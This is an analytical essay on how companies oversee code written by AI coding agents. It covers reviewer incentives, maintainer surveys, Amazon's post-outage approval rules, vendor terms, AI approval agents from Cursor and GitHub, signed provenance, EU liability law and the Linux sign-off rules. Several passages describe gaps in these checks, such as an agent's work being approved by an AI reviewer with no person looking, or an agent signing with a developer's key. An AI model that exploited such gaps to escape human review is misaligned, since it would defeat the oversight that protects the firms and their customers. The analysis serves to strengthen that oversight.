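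However, she feels the delay more than the possible loss. The delay is certain, and by Friday everyone on the team will know who caused it, while nobody will see a loss she prevents. A manager who is judged on meeting the release date has the same reason to underrate the fault, and may be able to overrule her.

Someone needs that power, if only because an urgent repair can't always wait until a reviewer is available. But the decision is likely to be better if whoever makes it isn't responsible for the deadline and has to give a reason.

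A junior engineer may also hesitate to block a change by a colleague who will comment on her promotion, and may doubt her own judgement even when she is right. A firm could test for this by extending the halt drills proposed in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. It could plant a fault in a senior engineer's change shortly before a deadline, have a junior reviewer object, and see whether the objection still stands at release.

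Reviewers also have less reason to refuse if their employer doesn't value reviewing. The company that He and colleagues studied measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. By that measure, an hour reading a colleague's code adds nothing to the reviewer's output, and refusing to approve the code keeps the colleague's output lower. If the company counted reviews instead, a six-minute approval would get the same credit as an afternoon of careful reading.

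In guidelines published on 27 October 2026, Amazon warned its engineers that the number of code changes or reviews and measures of AI use are "deeply flawed" ways to judge teams, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* (2026). It preferred "long-term outcomes" but still let managers consider the counts with care. In May, it shut down an internal leaderboard because employees were using AI unnecessarily to climb it.

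Long-term outcomes are a better basis for rewarding careful review, because a reviewer who approves quickly may later share the consequences of an outage. But outcomes can still fail to show the value of a good refusal. If the payments reviewer blocks the ten-minute rule, the cafés get paid as usual and the results don't show her part in it. A manager would have to look at what reviewers blocked as well as what the team released.

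### Maintainers who can say no

Open-source maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, are often freer to refuse than employees are. A maintainer usually shares no manager or deadline with a stranger who sends a pull request. She can close the request unread, and the contributor can still use the change in a private copy of the software. An employee who closed a colleague's request unread would soon have to explain why.

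In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers how they decide which AI-written pull requests deserve their time. They emailed developers at public addresses from open-source projects and advertised the survey on LinkedIn. After removing one response without consent and 21 largely incomplete ones, they had 239 participants from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. People with strong feelings about AI-written contributions may have been more likely to respond.

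More than three-quarters said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common in their projects. One described the problem as a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

Most applied some extra test before starting a detailed review. Two-thirds wanted the automated checks to pass first, 57% wanted a clear description of the change or its purpose, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria regardless of who or what had written the code.

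Rahman and colleagues also asked what made reviewers postpone or skip an AI-written pull request. Respondents could choose several reasons.

| Reason for postponing or skipping the review | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Vague or generic AI-written description | 65% |
| Very large change, not divided into clear parts | 51% |
| Changed behaviour but no tests | 51% |
| Unfamiliar code without context or reasons | 46% |
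| Failing checks that nobody had tried to fix | 40% |
| Contributor had ignored earlier comments | 34% |

When reviewers suspected that a newcomer had sent AI-written code with little commitment to the project, 56% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the code before reviewing it. Only 13% would refuse outright, closing a submission because it looked like unedited AI output. Reviewers therefore seem to use their power mostly to make contributors do more of the work.

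People were also less willing to accept a change that had passed its tests if they knew an AI system had written it. The difference was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. About 52% were likely to accept a human-written refactoring without further explanation, compared with 20% for an AI-written one. For security-sensitive code, the figures were only 8% and 5%. These gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI-written code always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation.

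The study relies on what reviewers said they do, and its overall percentages combine people who work in different settings, so it can't show how much more freely maintainers refuse than employees. Some evidence suggests that open-source projects have become harder to enter. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Afroz and colleagues on 294 repositories, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors fell 18% below the level estimated for those projects without AI-generated contributions. Maintainers may have become stricter, but the drop could also be due to worse contributions.

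Refusal has a downside in open source too. In an earlier study of people whose contributions were not accepted, about 30% said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. A maintainer who closes every contribution that looks machine-written will sometimes lose a newcomer who understood the code.

An employer could give its reviewers some of the maintainers' power by turning reasons for postponing a review into rules. If the payments company required authors to split any change over 300 lines, the reviewer could return the 600-line pull request without having to defend a personal objection. Some of the survey's respondents suggested similar rules, including a limit on how many AI-written pull requests one contributor may have open.

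These rules mainly protect the reviewer's time, though. The payments agent could split its work into three pull requests with clear descriptions and passing tests, and one of them would still contain the ten-minute rule.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one in which customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, describes a Financial Times report on what followed. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, reportedly planned to require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. An internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other factors.

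Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company also denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

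The two accounts remain hard to reconcile. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and that the later one no longer named AI-assisted changes as a factor. Amazon may have removed an embarrassing admission or corrected an early guess.

Amazon did reportedly require more approvals from some engineers, but based on which system they were changing. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents about a temporary programme for roughly 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers working on these systems had to get additional approvals, document their changes and follow automated reliability checks. According to NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across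 critical engineering systems*, Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Amazon again denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change.

It makes more sense to choose changes by the importance of the system than by whether AI helped. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests eventually carried the AI label, so a rule for AI-assisted changes would have covered nearly every change, including trivial fixes. An engineer in a hurry could also avoid such a rule by not mentioning the AI tool, while hiding that a change affects payments is much harder.

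The reported rule would also have taken a lot of senior engineers' time. If a senior engineer approves changes for five colleagues who each submit ten AI-assisted changes a week, 20 minutes per change adds up to nearly 17 hours a week. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025. It had earlier made peer review mandatory after an outage linked to its coding tool Kiro, and Last Week in AWS objects that this measure also needed the people the company was laying off. Amazon disputes that job cuts led to more disruptions, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*.

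On Amazon's account, senior sign-off might not have helped with the one AI-related incident, because the senior engineer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date. Limiting how far one engineer's mistake can spread would have reduced the damage even if nobody knew about the wiki.

If the temporary programme ran for its planned 90 days, it ended around June 2026. Amazon does not appear to have published figures on whether outages fell or how often the additional approvers refused a change. A fall in outages would be weak evidence that the approvals worked. Four serious incidents in one week is unusual, so the following weeks would probably have had fewer even without a new rule. Amazon also introduced the approvals together with more documentation and automated checks. It could have learned more by using the documentation and checks on all 335 systems and adding the approvals on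 a random half.

### Approval by an outside board

The best-known research on additional approvals predates coding agents. DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google Cloud, surveyed technology workers about how their organisations approve and release changes. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim examined approval by someone outside the team, such as a manager or a change advisory board (a committee that approves proposed changes). Organisations that required outside approval released software less often, took longer to get changes into use and recovered more slowly from failures, and their changes were no less likely to fail.

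DORA's 2019 report had similar findings. Organisations with this kind of outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and DORA found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because DORA's measure of performance included how often an organisation released software and how long a change took to reach users. A board that meets once a week slows both almost by definition, so it could make an organisation more likely to be classed as a low performer without making its software any worse.

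The finding about failed changes is more relevant, but it is also a correlation. Banks and other organisations with old, fragile systems may be more likely to have boards. If those boards prevented some failures, the organisations' failure rates could look average. An organisation might also set up a board because its changes kept failing. The survey answers also depended on what respondents knew about their organisation's failures.

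A board still seems unlikely to find many faults, because its members usually know less about the code than the team does and have many changes to get through in one meeting. If the payments company sent its change to a board, the members would probably see a short summary and a list of passing tests. Waiting for the meeting could also lead the team to combine several changes into one larger release, which makes it harder to find the cause when something breaks.

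A board that rarely finds coding errors can still be worth having if it coordinates changes that affect several teams, or gives someone outside the team real power to stop a release.

### What a second signatory adds

A second reviewer on the same team avoids some of these problems. If two reviewers each miss 40% of defects, and their misses are independent, 16% of defects (0.4 × 0.4) get past both. A third independent reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce this to 6.4%. If five of 100 changes are defective, one reviewer would let through two of them on average, and two reviewers would let through 0.8.

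Human reviewers can share blind spots, just as AI reviewers can. Suppose the agent's summary mentions the risky decision in half of the defective changes and leaves it out of the other half. Each reviewer misses 10% of the defects when the summary mentions the decision and 70% when it doesn't, which still averages 40%. The share that both miss is now

0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.25.

The same summaries mislead both reviewers, so 25% of the defects get past both. This happens even though the reviewers have not spoken to each other and neither has become worse at the job.

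Reviewers may also rely on each other. Suppose the second reviewer sees that a trusted colleague has approved the change, reads it less closely, and misses 70% of the defects that the colleague missed. Then 28% of all defects (0.4 × 0.7) get through. The first reviewer may relax too, knowing that somebody else will look. If that raises her miss rate to 60%, then 42% (0.6 × 0.7) get through, slightly more than the 40% that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

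| Reviewers | Missed by the first | Share of those also missed by the second | Defects that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 40% | – | 40% |
| Two independent reviewers | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Two who use the same summary | 40% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Second relies on the first | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Each relies on the other | 60% | 70% | 42% |

These rates are invented, not estimates for a real team, but earlier experiments make both problems plausible. Kaufman and Murali found that incomplete explanations made programmers more confident, and Tufano and colleagues found that developers given an AI review concentrated on the lines it had flagged. A human colleague's approval could have a weaker or stronger effect than an AI review.

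The second reviewer's time also has to come from somewhere. In Lijo's model, the chance of missing a fault after V minutes of checking is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If two independent reviewers each spend half of V, the chance that both miss it is

e^(−V/2κ) × e^(−V/2κ) = e^(−V/κ).

This equals the chance that one reviewer misses it in the full V minutes. If a firm requires a second signatory but allows no more review time, the model predicts no improvement. In practice, the result could be worse, because both people have to spend some of their time working out what the change is about.

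Two signatories also block more good changes. If either can block a change, and each independently objects to 10% of the good ones, together they block 19%.

A second signatory can bring the share of missed defects below 16% if she knows different things from the first. Suppose half of the defects are technical and half come from misunderstanding the business. The payments engineer misses 20% of the technical defects and 60% of the business ones, while a colleague who works with the shops misses 60% of the technical defects and 20% of the business ones. Each misses 40% overall, but together they miss only 12% of each type (0.2 × 0.6). Two engineers with the same strengths and weaknesses would miss 20% of all defects.

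Some reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues wanted rules of this kind. About 15% of the usable suggestions for team rules involved sending risky changes to a particular expert or stakeholder, such as the owner of the login system for a change to permissions. The second reviewer then has something different to check, and is less likely to assume that the first has already checked it.

The payments company could ask the engineer whether the code does what the developer intended, and ask the colleague who works with the shops which real purchases the new rule would reject. It could hide each answer until both had answered, so that neither could rely on the other's approval. The colleague wouldn't need to read all 600 lines, but she would need to see the ten-minute rule itself, and the agent's summary might leave it out.

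## What an approval records, and what vendors' terms assign to the user

Suppose the engineer and her colleague both approve the payments change, and the cafés complain three weeks later. The company's inquiry starts with the pull request, which shows a green approval mark beside each of their names. How much those marks prove depends partly on how the company set up its tools, and the terms it accepted when it bought them help determine who bears the loss.

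Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared vendors' terms with their product documentation. In August 2026 they collected 121 items, including the documentation of four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 18 policy documents from seven vendors. They searched these for statements about nine steps, from assigning a task to deploying the result. The second version of the study, from September 2026, has not been peer-reviewed. It covers what vendors publish, so it cannot show what their customers do, and it leaves out some well-known agents, such as OpenAI's Codex.

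### Compulsory and optional checks

Farrag and Saber classify checks on an agent's work by whether the work can proceed without the check and whether a person performs it, which gives four combinations. The examples below come from Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, and GitHub, where many companies and open-source projects store and review their code.

| | A person checks | Software checks |
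|---|---|---|
| The work cannot proceed without the check | Someone must click a button before GitHub runs automated jobs on code from Copilot's agent | GitHub blocks a merge until certain tests pass, if the project requires them |
| The work can proceed anyway | GitHub advises users to check the agent's pull requests thoroughly before merging | Bugbot, Cursor's AI reviewer, comments on pull requests |

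GitHub requires the approval click because the automated jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. In its documentation, GitHub tells people to review the code before they click, but it can enforce only the click. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this requirement so that they get test results sooner, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

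Farrag and Saber classified 18 such mechanisms and found that 15 were compulsory in this sense. But the vendors say customers can turn 13 of those 15 on or off, or sometimes bypass them. The vendors didn't consistently state the default setting for nine of the 15, so Farrag and Saber inferred it and recorded all nine as off. A company that buys one of these tools therefore can't assume that a second person has to approve anything.

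### When software gives the approval

Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes an agent that assigns reviewers to pull requests and can approve the low-risk ones itself. A team sets the approval criteria and the highest risk level the agent may approve. The agent rates each change, applies any policy files in the repository and waits up to about eight minutes for Cursor's other AI reviewers. It won't approve the change if they report something that needs human review. But if one of them skipped the latest version of the change, the agent decides without that reviewer's findings.

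Simple bots have approved routine updates for years, but they follow fixed rules, such as accepting any minor update that passes its tests. Farrag and Saber argue that Cursor's agent is different because it judges the content of each change when deciding whether to approve it. They class it as a compulsory check by software because the agent doesn't approve changes above the risk limit.

When the agent declines to approve a change, the missing approval blocks the merge only if the repository requires approvals. By default, the agent's run still produces a successful status check, which a developer skimming a list of green marks could easily mistake for an approval. Teams can change this default.

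The agent also weakens the separation of duties in some firms. On Cursor's Team plans, every team member can edit the agent, so a developer could loosen the criteria for their own changes. A firm can guard against this by putting its rules in policy files, which override the agent's general settings. If a pull request alters those files, the agent applies the earlier version or requires human review.

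GitHub is stricter about the agent that writes code. It doesn't let Copilot's cloud agent approve or merge a pull request. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, someone other than the person who gave the agent the task must approve the change. This stops a developer from acting as the independent reviewer of work she assigned to an agent. If the repository requires no approvals, she can still assign the task and merge the result alone.

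GitHub introduced its own AI approvals about two weeks after Farrag and Saber had collected their documents. It announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that Copilot's review tool, which is separate from the agent that writes code, could give approvals that count towards the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Unless an administrator turns it on, the tool leaves only comments, which GitHub doesn't count. Administrators also choose which files the tool may approve, and new changes cancel its approval.

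A few days before that announcement, GitHub (2026) had extended the review tool to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. The September announcement doesn't exclude these pull requests from the new approvals. If such approvals count, a developer could give Copilot a task, have Copilot approve the result and merge it herself without a second person looking at it. GitHub's documentation still requires a person to review the agent's pull requests, so GitHub may block this combination, but a company that relies on the rule should test whether it does.

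Other vendors offer similar features. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* describes automatic approval for changes that get a perfect score from the company's AI reviewer, and recommends it only for low-risk changes. cubic has a trial mode that approves nothing but shows which changes its AI would have approved. Its documentation suggests that a team might wait longer to allow AI approvals for payments code than for documentation.

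### What customers agree to

The terms of AI coding tools generally give customers rights to the code a tool produces and make them, rather than the vendor, responsible for checking that it is correct and lawful. Treude (2026) found this in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, which analysed 14 policy documents covering nine tools, as they stood on 12 February 2026. OpenAI's terms, for example, require users to evaluate output for accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate". A broader study of generative AI services, *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), found that all the terms it examined made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the vendor's requirements.

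Vendors differ more on who pays for a claim. Replit requires customers to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of its platform. OpenAI protects some business customers against claims over its output, unless they ignored or disabled relevant safety features.

Many vendors also limit their liability to customers. Cursor's *Terms of Service* cap it at the amount the customer paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater. Suppose the payments company pays Cursor $2,000 a month and the cafés lose $50,000. Even if the company had a valid claim, Cursor would owe it at most $12,000, as far as the law allows such a cap. The terms also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. A large customer may have negotiated a separate agreement that replaces these terms.

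It makes sense for the customer to be responsible for checking, because the payments company can find out how cafés sell coffee, while the vendor has no reason to know. But Treude points out that the terms treat everything an agent does as the user's own use of a tool, however many steps it took without supervision. That suits an assistant whose suggestions a developer accepts one at a time better than an agent that edits nine files and decides what counts as a duplicate payment. Products also rarely display these duties, so the developers who are supposed to perform them may never have read them.

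Cursor's terms make users "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions". A separate clause makes users solely responsible for the effects of a feature that runs code without human review. Neither clause mentions an agent that evaluates a change and approves it.

Farrag and Saber don't call this a contradiction, because a customer who delegates the evaluation would ordinarily remain responsible for it. They object that an approval from the agent and an approval from a person leave the same kind of record, so nobody can tell from the approval whether the user evaluated anything. Cursor warns that the product "does not replace a full code review", and that warning was still on its page in late November 2026.

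The duty to evaluate suggestions hasn't changed much either. Schneider (2025) reports in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Cursor added its warnings about errors and the user's risk in June 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks online terms, shows the same wording in a version dated 3 September 2026, in *User Responsibility for AI Suggestion Accuracy*.

GitHub's terms depend on who the customer is. They explicitly require individual users to review, test and validate output before using it. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in three documents that GitHub provides for large customers. One of the three is specifically about AI, and its only clause on responsibility makes customers solely responsible for applications and agents they create. That clause doesn't clearly cover Copilot's agent, which GitHub created, so large customers may have no written duty to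 check Copilot's code.

Contracts between businesses often leave such duties to general commercial law. Farrag and Saber doubt that this fully explains the gap, because Anthropic states the duty in both its consumer and its commercial terms. Sourcegraph, another vendor of coding tools, also states it in short AI terms for business customers. Farrag and Saber did not retrieve the Microsoft terms that GitHub's AI document refers to, and a customer can have a legal duty that no contract mentions, so their finding about what GitHub wrote may not match what its customers are obliged to do.

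A customer may struggle even to work out which document applies. GitHub's April 2026 terms refer business users of Copilot to a document that GitHub had already retired on 5 March. The retired document is probably one of those Treude read in February.

The contracts also don't specify which approval would fulfil the duty to check. None of the 18 policy documents refers to any of the nine steps as a step in software development. Where "assignment" appears, for instance, it means transferring a contract or licence. The duty applies to output in general, so the payments company can't tell from the contract whether to check the code at review, at merge or before release.

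### What an inquiry can recover

Three weeks after the release, an investigator at the payments company can usually see which accounts approved the pull request, when, and which version of the code they approved. She should then compare that version with the one that was merged. GitHub can cancel approvals when new code arrives, but Farrag and Saber believe this setting is off by default. A project can let GitHub merge a change automatically once it meets all the requirements, perhaps hours after the review. If a colleague with write access adds more code in the meantime, the automatic merge still goes ahead.

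Readers also have to interpret the names in these records. Copilot's agent is listed as the author of its code, with the person who started the task as co-author. Claude Code replies to reviewers from the developer's account, and only a label in the text shows that an agent wrote the reply. Cursor's approval agent may use the account access of whoever configured it, and Farrag and Saber found no page stating that GitHub would mark its approvals as coming from an agent. Records can also differ between systems. With some settings, a change merged through Cursor's merge queue can appear in GitHub as closed rather than merged.

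GitHub's audit log, a separate record of activity in an organisation, adds little because it keeps entries about reviews for only 180 days and doesn't distinguish an approval from a review that contains only comments. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, the published record could not show who had endorsed a change. This seems too pessimistic. GitHub counts approvals, but not comments, towards the required number, so it must store the distinction, and the pull request page normally continues to show it. The log's limits matter more if somebody has deleted the repository, and the page with it.

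The investigator can't recover how carefully the engineer read the code. The approval doesn't show whether she opened the file with the ten-minute rule, how long she looked at it or what she thought it did. Farrag and Saber examined all 36 combinations of the four tools and nine steps and found no document describing a record that the user had done the checking the terms require.

A claim that something doesn't exist depends on how thorough the search was. Farrag and Saber made eight narrower claims that the documents lacked something, and five turned out to be wrong when other readers re-tested them. Two of the pages that disproved them were not cited in the first search. The broader claim could fail in the same way, and Farrag and Saber advise readers to weigh it with that in mind. It is still plausible, because a click doesn't record what the person knew when she clicked.

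A written comment is better evidence than a silent approval, which records only a click. Half the pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied had silent approvals. If the engineer had asked why the window was ten minutes, the investigator would know that she had at least noticed it. GitHub also now lets people record why they resolved a comment from Copilot's review tool. That is useful if they give a real reason, but someone can type "not relevant" without having thought about it.

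The reasons for a rejection can be just as hard to reconstruct. Farrag and Saber cite research by Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 agent-written pull requests that people had reviewed. About a third of the rejected ones contained no visible reason. Among the merged ones, 5.5% had no visible interaction. As with silent approvals, the lack of a visible record doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

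### What a signature proves

Signed provenance records make part of this history harder to falsify. A provenance record describes how software was produced, such as which code went into it and which system built it. The signer uses a secret key to calculate a short code, called a digital signature, from the record. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that secret key and that the record hasn't changed since.

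Farrag and Saber name in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore as projects for securing such records. These projects can establish that a particular step took place and that a named identity carried it out. With them, the payments company could prove that its build system ran the tests and that the program on its servers came from the version its reviewers approved, not from code that somebody swapped in afterwards.

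The records would not show that anyone had reviewed the change properly. Every signature in the chain could be valid even with the ten-minute rule in the code, because the company signed and released exactly what its reviewers had approved. Passing test results can also be signed, but a signature doesn't mean the tests covered the second coffee.

Even the named identity may be less informative than it looks. Cursor's cloud agents sign their commits (saved changes to the code), and GitHub marks them as verified. The mark confirms that the commit came from Cursor, but not whether a person or an agent wrote the code. A signature identifies only the key used, so an agent with access to a developer's signing key could produce a valid signature in her name.

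Newer proposals would cover more of an agent's work. Farrag and Saber describe one by Rhodes and Kang that lets a validator confirm that an agent stayed within rules set in advance. This check doesn't establish that the rules were good. The payments agent could have followed all its rules and still treated the second coffee as a duplicate.

The company could also ask its reviewers to sign a more specific statement, for example that two identical purchases five minutes apart would produce two charges. A valid signature would be strong evidence that the engineer had made the statement, but it wouldn't prove that she had checked it. An investigator could still test the statement against the code, which isn't possible with a green mark.

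## Who is held responsible, and whether that makes reviewers more careful

If the payments engineer had signed a false statement about the second coffee, the company would know whom to question. The cafés would still bring their claim against the company, and in some industries a regulator might also punish a senior manager. Any consequences for the engineer would come mostly from her employer.

An engineer who approves AI-written code usually faces little legal risk. Courts in many countries make employers pay for harm that employees carelessly cause at work, and a claimant has little reason to pursue an engineer whose employer has far more money. The employer may then try to recover the money from her, but courts can restrict this. In Germany, for example, an employee who was only very slightly negligent owes her employer nothing. The engineer can still lose a promotion, her right to approve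 code or her job, and her employer may need much less evidence for that than a court would.

### What the firm owes under EU product law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products that firms put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products launched on 9 December covered by neither law. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected this.

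Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Review therefore protects a firm under this law only by finding faults, and the firm can't escape liability by showing that two engineers reviewed the change thoroughly. It generally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but the fact that one reviewer missed a fault in six minutes doesn't prove that.

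The cafés could not recover the missing payments under the directive. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for professional data or property used only for professional purposes. The missing payments are a purely financial loss, so the cafés would have to rely on their contract or other national law.

Suppose instead that a coding agent changes a photo-storage app, a reviewer approves the change, and the update deletes a family's pictures. The family could claim against the app's maker, but could recover for sentimental value only if national law allows it. The maker couldn't defend itself by showing that the app worked when it first went on sale, because that defence does not cover defects in software updates under the manufacturer's control. A liability cap in the app's terms, like the ones coding-tool vendors use, would not limit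 the family's claim under the directive.

Once the family has presented enough facts to make its claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include review comments and the agent's logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

The duty covers only evidence the company has, but a company might not gain by keeping no logs. The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. Without logs, the company might struggle to rebut that presumption.

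The family might also have a claim against the coding agent's vendor, but this is less clear. The agent is software and therefore a product, but it is not a component of the app it wrote. The family would probably have to show that the agent was defective and that this defect caused the loss.

### Rules about who must check

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the person who checks. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the output or stop the system, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Under Article 26(2), organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties resemble the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz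 and colleagues set out, although Article 26(2) doesn't specifically mention time.

The duties do not apply to most code review, though. Farrag and Saber point out that nothing in the act's classification makes coding agents high-risk. If a bank uses an agent to write a system that decides who gets a loan, that system may be high-risk. But Article 14 would concern how the bank's staff oversee the loan decisions, not how its engineers reviewed the code.

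An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The payments company must follow a more specific rule, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It applies to organisations that handle card data, and card networks and banks enforce it mainly through contracts. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires a company to review its custom software for security vulnerabilities before release. Human reviewers must not have written the code and must know about code review and secure coding. Management must also approve the change. Someone with formal responsibility for releases can count as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

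A manual review therefore involves an author, a reviewer and a third person who approves the release. But these requirements apply only to manual review. The standard also allows automated review and doesn't require an independent human reader for it. Its wording leaves unclear whether a developer who gave an agent a task counts as the author of the agent's code.

Even a strict manual review under this standard could let the ten-minute rule through. Reviewers are meant to look for security vulnerabilities, and an attacker gains little when a shop's software doesn't charge for a second coffee.

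### The fine for TSB's technology chief

British banking regulators can hold a senior manager personally responsible for how a bank runs its technology. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new IT platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform immediately began to fail (Financial Reporter, *PRA fines former TSB CIO under SMCR rules over IT failures*). The failures affected 5.2 million customers, some of whom waited more than six months for normal service, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress (Financial Planning Today, *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*).

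In December 2022, regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. Four months later, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled early. The reduced fine was about one six-hundredth of the bank's.

Abarca had broken a rule requiring senior managers to take reasonable steps to make their part of the business comply with regulation. The regulator's case concerned his supervision of SABIS, the migration's main supplier, which relied on suppliers of its own. According to the notice, quoted in The Stack, TSB still had not ensured eight weeks before the move that SABIS's way of managing those suppliers was fully developed and met TSB's policy. The law firm Macfarlanes says the regulator also found that Abarca should not have given TSB's board assurance in the way he did.

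The notice fining Abarca covers a little over two years, during which he had the authority to demand better evidence from the supplier and to warn the board. He was not fined for missing a bug. The payments reviewer had only six minutes for her review. Abarca's closest equivalent at her company would be a technology chief who tells the board that a person reviews every change, without finding out how long each review takes.

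The case shows that a regulator can punish poor oversight by the person who controls the conditions of the work. But the penalty came five years after the migration, and one case is not enough to establish whether such fines prevent failures or whether this one made technology chiefs at other banks more careful.

### What a Linux sign-off certifies

In the Linux kernel project, a sign-off has a narrow legal meaning. Anyone who submits a patch, or proposed change, adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. According to *Sign your work*, a copy of the kernel's instructions, this line certifies that the contributor wrote the patch or otherwise has the right to submit it as open source. Someone who passes on another person's unmodified patch can sign because that person already made the same declaration.

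Linux developers introduced the declaration in 2004, after the software company SCO claimed that Linux contained its code. It was a response to a copyright problem, so signers don't promise that the code works or even that they have read it closely. The project has a separate line, "Reviewed-by", for people who have done a technical review and consider the patch sound. Even these reviewers state explicitly that they don't guarantee it will work.

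The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally make the copyright declaration it represents. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-written code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. But the sign-off has never certified that anyone reviewed the code, so the declaration may still be true if a contributor signs without reading it.

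Under the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors must also understand and be able to defend everything they submit. A maintainer can ask for a fuller explanation to check this. If contributors can't defend their code, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review, a modest penalty that they can apply the same day.

Until recently, the kernel's rules also asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line if an AI tool had helped. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%, carried the line. One maintainer guessed that around 90% of contributors used AI. Some contributors hadn't read the rule, and others feared a backlash. Leading kernel developers agreed in October 2026 to drop the line, and by early November the AI guidance no longer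 asked for it.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said he expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. A contributor can hide a lack of understanding as easily as the use of an AI tool, so a duty to understand could fail in the same way as the duty to disclose. But a maintainer can test understanding by asking about the code. If the payments developer had to explain why two identical purchases within ten minutes must be one payment, he might notice the fault while explaining.

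### Blame without control

A firm that names a responsible person may also use that person to protect itself. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator can be blamed when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

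One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators made serious mistakes after a valve stuck open. They thought the valve had closed because a light on their control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The payments reviewer's green marks could mislead her in a similar way.

If the company takes away her right to approve payments code, it can tell the cafés that it has dealt with the cause, but the next reviewer will still have six minutes. The worst practical effect of a crumple zone may be that the company stops investigating before it reaches the decisions that made a careful review impossible.

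The outage linked to Amazon's tool Kiro shows how hard it can be to tell whether a person is being fairly held responsible or is a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system's failure. When the Financial Times reported the link in February 2026, Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. That may be correct, and any tool could have done damage with the same access. But Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in finding the user at fault. It has also introduced a peer review requirement, which suggests that it did more than blame the user.

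The idea of a crumple zone can also excuse too much. The payments reviewer knew she had six minutes for 600 lines. She could have refused to approve them, though that would have caused her some trouble, and a person who approves code without reading it and tells nobody has chosen to do so. Elish's argument rests on case studies, which show that the pattern exists but not how common it is among software teams.

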